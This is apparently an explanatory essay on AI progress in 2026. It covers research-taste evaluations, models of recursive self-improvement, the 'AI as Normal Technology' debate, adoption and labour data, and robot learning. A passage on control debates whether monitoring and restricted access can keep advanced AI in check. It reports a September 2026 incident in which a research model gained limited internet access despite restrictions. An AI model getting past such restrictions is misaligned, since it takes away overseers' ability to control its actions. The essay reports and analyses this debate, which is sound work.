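The models also had clear weaknesses. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

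None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most combined or adjusted published methods. But none of the human submissions contained an invention either, and 72% of them combined existing parts. The tasks show that AI can do the ordinary work of finding improvements very efficiently, but they can't show whether it would produce something as important as the transformer.

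Researchers often have to decide what counts as success, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. This roughly halved the models' multipliers, but with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also provides the problem to solve, and its experiments fit on one chip. Choosing the problem, or predicting how a method will behave in a training run thousands of times larger, may be much harder.

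The results still matter for forecasts of the loop. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, helped build a model in which better research taste alone can make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with Kokotajlo's own assumptions. The share rose to 88% when Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that all research taste improves as quickly as the part they measured. They call this a naive extrapolation, and its weakest part is the assumption that taste in choosing problems improves that quickly too.

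### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past trends, a model needs about 15% more effective compute to gain one point on the index. If r is 1, the loop can therefore sustain itself when a model that scores one point higher makes research about 15% more productive.

To compare this with actual progress, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was roughly zero. The gain per point is then:

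ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

That is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But they think the benefit of each point is rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. The calculation leaves out the value of choosing better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add it, the loop can sustain itself under most of the assumptions they consider, provided AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop often can't sustain itself.

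Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In an earlier METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that range also applied to AI researchers, the gain per point would be 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible if staff at the leading companies greatly exaggerate how much AI helps them.

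Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings six weeks later weaken that argument, since they suggest the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. His main claim could still hold, because faster progress can still depend on more chips and people.

His conclusion also concerns how quickly AI will improve, and it is compatible with AI surpassing people. He expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, thinks AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion. A weak loop is therefore a reason to expect AI to pass human ability later, but not to expect it to stay below that level permanently.

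### How a loop could start and then stop

An accelerating loop need not carry on indefinitely. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a number like the one that shows whether an epidemic is growing:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and other delays, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, but the effect fades if R is below 1.

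In Burtsev's main example, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Progress is twice as hard at AGI as it is today, and five times as hard at superintelligence. If R starts at 3 and the benefit of each improvement stays the same, R falls to 1.5 at AGI and 0.6 at superintelligence, so the loop stops amplifying somewhere between them. AI would keep improving after that, but more slowly, unless a new method moved the limit.

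The time needed to build each new model also limits how fast improvements compound. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, even with unlimited AI researchers. Companies can also strengthen each other's loops. Two companies might each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and 0.5 from copying each other, for a combined value of 1.1.

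Burtsev chose these capability levels for illustration, and nobody has measured χ or σ. The model is most useful for showing that rapid progress differs from a self-sustaining loop. A company can improve its AI quickly by buying chips even if R is below 1, and when R has just passed 1, the loop may be too weak to notice.

Paul Christiano made a related argument against a sudden explosion in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected AI that was fairly useful for research to arrive before AI that was extremely useful for it, so progress would speed up over years, though he still expected it to become very fast. AI's share of research work has risen gradually, which fits his account better than Good's single machine, but it also fits a feedback loop that later stalls for lack of ideas or chips.

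### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where AI went from failing at school contests to proving famous theorems in about two years. He argues that AI's weakness at asking profound new questions matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand ideas, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. Trying thousands of variations and combining ideas from nearby fields may therefore be even more valuable there than in mathematics.

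Patel's main example is the transformer. He says AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because its main ingredients already existed. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it. The TasteVal results give this some support, since most of the experts' best submissions also combined known ideas.

Results in AI research are harder to check than results in mathematics. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Testing it properly can take thousands of chips running for weeks. AI could therefore generate promising methods much faster than a company could find out which ones work.

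Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow to overcome the rapidly rising cost of better models. He also thinks adding agents brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about resource shortages or politics. He accepts that designing and running experiments could soon be ten times faster, but doubts that forming hypotheses and building intuition will speed up as much, because researchers have to understand results and agree on them with colleagues.

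That last limit applies only while people stay closely involved. A company could let AI systems share results with each other without waiting for its staff to understand them. It would then lose much of its ability to notice mistakes or dangerous behaviour, which is a good reason not to do this, but it might do so anyway.

Lambert says major breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind. Without them, he expects AI mainly to help companies sustain their current progress as it becomes more expensive to make. Sustaining that progress could still take AI past human ability, given how fast AI is already improving.

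### From AI research to other work

Patel forecasts AI that matches the best experts in every field. A strong feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, would not be enough on its own to produce this, because AI could become much better at making AI more efficient without becoming much better at running a school or choosing a medical treatment.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop of AI improving AI to continue. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, and that this would probably favour software, games and mathematics, where computers can check results quickly.

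Even within AI research, some parts may improve faster than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. If AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would then depend on the other process, which might need original ideas or data from outside the company.

AI that does AI research could still lead to broad ability in two main ways. It might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples and retain what they learn on the job, so that a model could enter a new profession much as a person does. Or it might become so good at building and scoring practice tasks that companies could cheaply train AI for one field after another. The second way would be slower in fields where the necessary information comes from patients, customers or laboratory experiments, because faster software research doesn't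 make a clinical trial finish sooner.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the previous best score on freelance projects, so some of the progress during Anthropic's acceleration reached work outside AI research. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on Epoch AI's everyday tasks.

A good test would be to repeat METR's analysis using work that people judge, such as freelance projects and research reports. If AI also began to improve twice as fast at that work, the benefits would be spreading. If progress sped up only on well-specified tasks, AI research would be making AI more uneven. The evidence of spreading would be stronger if a model used a learning method invented by AI to master a varied job, such as video editing, after a few weeks beside an experienced worker and without any practice tasks made for that job.

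## How AI could transform society without exceeding people

AI could change society a great deal even if faster AI research improves it only at tasks whose results can be checked, and it stays worse than experts at most other tasks. Customers often accept work that is worse than the best if it costs far less, and one very strong ability can matter a lot if it affects systems that everyone depends on.

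### Cost and copies

Once a model can do a task, that task keeps getting cheaper. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software would make a fixed task at least four times cheaper each year:

cost after t years = cost today / 4^t

A workload that costs $1 billion today would then become affordable to almost anyone within ten years:

| Years from now | Cost |
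|---|---|
| 5 | About $1 million |
| 6 | About $250,000 |
| 8 | About $15,000 |
| 10 | Just under $1,000 |

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the estimate. Part of that fall comes from price competition, which can't keep lowering prices once companies are selling at cost.

Genewein and colleagues call the likely result "cognitive industrialization". Factories made many goods cheap and standard, and AI companies could do the same for any thinking that current models can do. Buyers could then switch between suppliers as they do with electricity. This would not require more capable models. In 2026, for example, AI moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If such a job cost a few dollars, any school or small firm with old software could try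 it.

Costs could fall less in practice. Useful work may require larger models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both use more AI as it gets cheaper. Companies may also use their extra computation for research instead of for serving customers.

The calculation also includes only the cost of computation. If AI produces a report for $10 and a specialist charges $90 to check it, making the AI free would cut the total cost by only 10%. Cheap AI therefore matters most where checking is also cheap, or where mistakes do little harm, as in translating hotel reviews.

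### Doing part of a job

AI can reduce the number of jobs in an occupation even if it can't do any of those jobs completely. In a talk on the economics of AI, Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks and says that AI automates tasks rather than whole jobs. If AI takes over 40% of the work in a ten-person office, six people can do what ten did before, or ten people can do two-thirds more. Which of these happens depends largely on whether lower prices attract enough new customers to keep all ten busy.

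AI can also change how much experience is worth. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. A system no better than the top workers can therefore raise average performance and erode the advantage that earned those workers higher pay.

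### One powerful skill

Finding flaws in software is a narrow skill, but power grids, banks and hospitals all depend on software. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used programs. Genewein and colleagues mention a project where AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Such flaws can let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

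Defenders benefit only after people have reviewed software patches and installed them on millions of machines. An attacker needs just one unpatched machine, and doesn't have to wait for regulators or staff training. The harm from AI that can find security flaws could therefore spread faster than the benefits.

### The slowest step

Most useful work goes through several steps, and people have to do some of them. A standard formula gives the effect on the whole process:

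speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. If AI instantly does the part that took 80% of the original time and people do the rest at their old speed, the process still takes 20% as long as before, so it runs at most five times faster.

The limit rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks, from 20 times when 95% is automated to 100 times when 99% is. Automation could have modest effects for years and then much larger ones as the last human steps disappear, so small effects today are weak evidence that they will stay small.

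AI also creates new work, because someone has to check its output. If checking the automated 80% takes a quarter of the time people used to spend doing that work, the speed-up falls from 5 times to 2.5 times. Skipping the checks can be dangerous. Epic, which makes hospital records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

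Liability keeps people involved even where AI performs well, because a doctor or engineer who may be held responsible for a mistake has good reason to check the work first. Regulation can also add steps that no amount of thinking can shorten. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight, making the process only 1.5 times as fast.

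Organisations also have to change how they work. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. As David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the large productivity gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

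None of these slow steps is permanent. If AI does a bank's paperwork but loans are still waiting for approval, the bank can move staff from paperwork to approvals. A company also gains more from automating or removing a slow step as the rest of the process becomes more valuable.

### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, built a general theory around these delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide the process into four stages, and in his talk Narayanan describes the obstacles at each stage and a way to measure progress.

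| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Models can do a task but not reliably | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
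| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms adapt | Many people have to agree on changes | Economic statistics |

The later stages can also slow the earlier ones. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of driverless cars needed two decades, because each version had to work well enough on real roads before they could safely use it to collect more data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar real-world experience in other areas where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult.

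In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect AI to affect society gradually even if its capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They thought it strange that the disappointing release of GPT-5 had won their theory supporters, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't lose it any.

They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most tasks. They point out that better tools and institutions have given people enormous power over their surroundings, even though human brains have hardly changed. They therefore compare AI with people who use tools, including AI, rather than with an unaided brain. In his talk, Narayanan distinguishes tasks where people are limited by computing power, such as chess, from tasks where they are limited by something else. Medical research, for instance, lacks knowledge that only experiments can supply.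 He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. The proofs of 2026 suggest that more tasks are like chess than he expected, at least in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it only the access it needs and build in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will be directing and supervising AI, and that businesses will mostly want this oversight because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

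### What critics reject

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the much faster scenario *AI 2027*. They argue that the boldest users will set the pace, not cautious hospitals and courts. AI companies can use new models for research immediately, and governments and armies may follow. The paper also argues that individuals can bypass their institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

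Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much measured adoption depends on the survey question. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

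The argument about bold users is strongest where newcomers can compete freely. A software start-up built around AI can take customers from a slower rival within months, but it can't open a hospital without a licence. A doctor can still consult a chatbot privately, so individual habits may change years before institutions do.

Alexander and colleagues also question whether AI must learn slowly from experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't require two decades of trials. An AI that learned from as few examples as people do would need far less real-world practice. The objection is serious, but it depends on a kind of learning that developers haven't yet achieved for messy jobs.

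Both sides accept that some errors are unavoidable, but Alexander and colleagues see no reason why human accuracy should be the limit. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as political forecasters could get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified amateurs who did better, and teams with statistical tools did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, because better training and tools raised human ability. The two sides still disagree about whether AI alone can clearly beat a trained team with simple tools, which a forecasting contest could settle.

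The argument about control has higher stakes. Alexander and colleagues think monitoring and restricted access will work while AI is close to human level. They compare relying on these measures beyond that level to using ordinary computer security against a state intelligence service. OpenAI paused work in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident gives some support to both sides, because the restrictions failed but people noticed.

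A 2025 analysis of the essay, *Lab vs. Life*, reduces the theory to a prediction that AI will not quickly become so general and intelligent that past technologies are a poor guide, and a choice by companies and governments to keep people in charge even when removing them would be faster or cheaper. Market pressure might support that choice while AI is unreliable, but it would probably work against it once AI made fewer mistakes than its supervisors.

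### The 2026 version

Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organisation called STABL, they and Rishi Bommasani call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor gave such automation little space in their original essay because they thought obstacles outside the technology would slow AI's effects anyway. In their guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did automate AI research.

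Kapoor and colleagues' central claim is still that people and organisations will set the pace more than the technology will, but they now treat each obstacle as something to study and perhaps remove. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also want society to become more resilient to AI accidents and misuse that nobody managed to prevent.

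This makes the theory more useful for policy but harder to test, because it is consistent with AI transforming medicine within a few years if reforms succeed, or taking decades if they fail. Its clearest prediction is that better AI won't remove these obstacles on its own.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects AI that can replace people in much of human endeavour within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. Williams similarly argues that the best arguments of sceptics in general suggest AI's effects will be slower and smaller than its keenest supporters expect, but not that the supporters are wrong about the direction.

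### AI in breast screening

A Swedish mammogram trial of about 106,000 women shows how AI can change expert work without replacing experts. Normally, two radiologists examine each scan. In the AI group, a program estimated the risk of cancer from each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk scans.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI group's mammograms needed 44% fewer readings.

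With 44% fewer readings per woman, the same number of readings can cover almost 1.8 times as many women. The trial didn't test AI on its own, so it can't show whether the program is better than a radiologist. It is strong evidence that AI and radiologists together do better than two radiologists, at least in a national screening programme with experienced staff.

Reading mammograms is also only part of a radiologist's job. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections still show the profession growing. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the projected growth to any identified ability in which radiologists surpass AI.

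### Adoption, productivity and jobs

Surveys show that AI use has spread widely but takes up little working time. Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran that survey and repeated it a year later for *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. By then about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, and 5.7% of working hours involved it. The economists used the time savings that users reported to estimate that AI had raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

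Companies have been slower to adopt AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before.

Studies of employment disagree, partly because they look at different workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no significant effect on pay or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

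Employers may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff. If so, a study of existing workers would miss the earliest effects. But the American study wasn't an experiment, and technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The researchers tried to adjust for changes that affected whole firms, which makes the cutbacks a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

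All these figures predate the strongest models of late 2026. They show that earlier models didn't quickly have large effects, but that doesn't establish what agents that can finish a week's work will do.

Even heavy use of AI may bring society little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where lawyers on both sides of a case can use AI to produce more arguments. Each firm would do more work per hour, but courts might not decide cases any faster or more fairly.

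### Slow diffusion or limited ability?

National productivity growth would be low if a model couldn't do most desk work, but also if it could and nobody used it. Researchers have to look inside workplaces to tell the two cases apart.

Employers who are eager to automate and face few outside obstacles can help show whether limited ability or slow diffusion is holding AI back. Epoch AI needed no regulator's permission, knew the models well and wanted them to succeed, but it still couldn't hand over most of the tasks it tested, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Kapoor and colleagues also found limited ability when they asked agents to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If a hospital's AI matched its radiologists in careful trials but the law still required two human readings, the obstacle would be slow diffusion.

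Researchers could also track the effects of a single model after its release. If the main limit is how slowly organisations adapt, an unchanged model should become more useful to them for years as they reorganise around it. If the main limit is the model's ability, its effects should level off soon after people learn to use it, and further gains should require a better model. Companies usually replace their models too quickly for this test, but a workplace could keep using one open model.

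If old habits and systems are the main obstacle, new firms designed around AI should soon produce far more per worker than established ones. If AI can't do the work, the new firms will hire people for the same tasks as their rivals do. Time records would also help distinguish these explanations, since hours spent correcting AI's mistakes suggest limited ability, while hours spent waiting for approval suggest slow adoption.

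When an AI system is unreliable, it is harder to tell whether limited ability or outside rules are delaying its adoption. A hospital might reject a system that is right 99% of the time because nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. The hospital's safety rules would appear to be the obstacle, but a more reliable system might satisfy them. If adoption jumps soon after such a system appears and the rules haven't changed, limited ability was probably the main cause of the delay.

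## What robots can do and why physical skill lags

An AI could outperform people at every kind of thinking and still leave them much of the world's work until it had a body able to do it. A hospital whose AI read every scan perfectly would still need people to lift patients, insert needles and clean the wards. Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of general robotics out of their analysis, so their case for superintelligence doesn't include an estimate of when machines will have skilled hands, a sense of touch or bodies that run for years without breaking.

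Better AI reasoning would presumably help engineers design better robots. But someone still has to build the parts, and robots have to learn how real objects slip, bend and break, which text on the internet describes poorly.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to people, despite being extremely complex, because they evolved over a long time. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is so recent that people are still fairly bad at it, so computers can beat them at it more easily.

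This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, has held only in part. Computers recognise objects in photographs about as well as people do, and humanoid robots can dance and turn cartwheels. Some abstract thinking also turned out to be very hard to automate, since AI took until 2026 to prove famous theorems. The paradox holds best for manual tasks, as no robot can do everything a child does with a coat, a lunchbox and a pair of shoes.

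Robots became good at walking before they became good at handling small objects, possibly because a computer can simulate walking fairly accurately. A simulated robot can fall over a million times overnight, and what it learns works reasonably well on a real floor. Cloth, string and soft fruit are much harder to simulate. Evolution doesn't explain this order well. Animals could walk long before any of them could handle small objects, so if skills that evolved earlier were harder for robots, walking should have come second.

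Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a similar point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his conversation with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. He says dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics", whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. If AI's progress at a task depends on how easily it can practise, physical skill lags for much the same reason as open-ended office work, and the lag could shrink as developers find better ways for robots to practise.

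### From camera image to movement

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The newer general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google introduced the term in 2023 with a model called RT-2. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web what objects are, such as a dustpan. They then train it on recordings of robots so that it also learns how to hold the dustpan.

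Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that receives the request to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A system of this kind works in five steps:

1. **Sense.** Cameras show the room, and sensors in the joints measure the position of each arm and finger.
2. **Plan.** A reasoning model splits the request into smaller instructions, such as "walk to the table" and "pick up the can".
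3. **Choose movements.** The vision-language-action model turns the current instruction into a short sequence of movements.
4. **Move.** Simpler control programs adjust the motors many times a second to follow that sequence.
5. **Correct.** The robot looks again and chooses new movements. If a step has failed, the reasoning model can order another attempt.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, published exact details of the third step in *π₀* (2024). Its model calculates 50 movements at once:

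(a₁, a₂, …, a₅₀) = f(images, instruction, joint positions)

Each a is a set of target positions for all the robot's joints, and f is the neural network. On the company's faster robots, 50 movements cover one second. The robot carries out the first 25, then looks again and calculates another 50. Planning a short sequence makes the motion smoother and gives a large network time to run.

The drawback is that the robot may take up to half a second to react to a surprise, long enough for a dropped glass to fall more than a metre. Human fingers tighten on a slipping object in less than a tenth of a second.

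To correct a mistake, a robot must also notice it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's reasoning model now checks continuous video for failures during a task, whereas earlier versions examined still images. Parada says the combined system can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Where robots get their practice

Language models could start with text that people had already written. Robot developers have four main sources, each with a serious weakness.

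| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People operating robots by remote control | The exact movements that completed the task | Every hour occupies a robot and an operator |
| Videos of people working | An enormous supply of varied tasks | No record of forces or of the commands a robot would need |
| Simulation | Thousands of attempts at once | Poor imitation of cloth, liquids and friction |
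| The robot's own trials | Practice on the mistakes this robot makes | Slow, and a failure can break something |

Remote control is the most direct way to collect training data. A roboticist told Scientific American that an operator does a task hundreds of times through the robot, and developers then train a model on the recordings. A model already trained on other robots needs fewer examples. Parada says Google's smallest model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200.

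Robot simulations are becoming easier to set up because language models can do some of the work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon builds virtual copies of real scenes from camera footage and generates thousands of different practice runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model also analyzes videos of failed attempts and suggests causes. This speeds up robot training without making the robot's own model more intelligent, and is one way progress in language models can carry over to physical work.

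The supply of real robot data has grown quickly but is still small compared with text:

| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| DROID, gathered by 50 people at 13 institutions over a year (2024) | 350 |
| Physical Intelligence's π₀ (2024) | More than 10,000 |
| GEN-0, from the company Generalist AI (2025) | 270,000 |
| Time a person would need to read a large language model's training text | About 880 million |

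The last figure is the roboticist Ken Goldberg's 2025 estimate that reading a language model's training text would take 100,000 years. By that measure, GEN-0 had about 3,000 times less data than a language model. The comparison is crude because an hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, but hundreds of recordings of the same towel add little new information.

A thousand remotely operated robots working 16 hours a day would need about 150 years to close this gap. A million robots doing useful jobs could close it in under two months. Developers would therefore get much more training data once their robots were good enough for people to want, but they first have to build such robots with the data they can afford.

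Robot training may not need anything like 880 million hours of data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots to test how training data affects performance. Success in unfamiliar places rose predictably with the number of different rooms and objects in the data, while extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. For two simple tasks, four people gathered enough varied data in one afternoon for the robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects. A job with hundreds of tasks would require much more data, but the result suggests that developers should collect demonstrations in more places before collecting more in the same place.

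### Factories and unfamiliar homes

The best-known recent result comes from working car factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the newest version of Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model, which the company tested with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, the maker of the Apollo 2 humanoid. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins on production lines in Hungary and Germany and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

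The robot worked on a real line, which makes the result more convincing than a laboratory video, but this was a proof of concept that the makers ran themselves on one narrow task. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to more than 99%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 it would almost certainly be between 94% and 98%.

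Google also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. The same Chinese report that describes the simulated practice gives results for several of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
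| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large gains, though Google probably chose to publicise tasks that had improved a lot. Most adults could do all seven almost every time. Cloth remains difficult, and the model still fails more than half the time when folding trousers.

A factory engineer can keep the bins and lighting the same from day to day, but every home is different. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained a wheeled, two-armed robot on about 400 hours of recordings from roughly 100 homes, together with data from other robots and the web. The researchers then had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. As they added homes to the training data, performance rose until the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes. An unfamiliar home was no longer the main difficulty for these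 chores, since the robot still made mistakes but made similar ones in homes it knew.

The company's later *π\*0.6* (2025) let robots improve through their own trials. People stepped in to correct some mistakes, and a second network estimated how close the robot was to finishing. The main model then learned which movements had brought the robot closer than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

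Both studies used real robots, but the company designed and scored the tests of its own product. The studies are good evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence of how well the robots would perform over a year in an unfamiliar home.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, each controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The testers then changed the rooms, lighting and task details, and gave each model ten new scenes per task.

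Artificial Analysis had an advantage over robot developers who run their own tests because it had no robot to promote. But the humanoid was simulated, so its motors couldn't wear out and expensive parts couldn't break. A high score would be better evidence that a model can plan and learn from practice than that it could control a real humanoid.

Other results suggest that language models are better at deciding what to do than at doing it. RoboColiseum, another simulated test, compared four language models with Paimon, a model made for robots. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models did far better than Paimon at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

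RoboColiseum also tests the effect of removing parts of the control system. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier moves, the robot solved two of four block-placing puzzles instead of all four. In both failures, it had picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. The samples are small, but the results show how much physical skill depends on correction.

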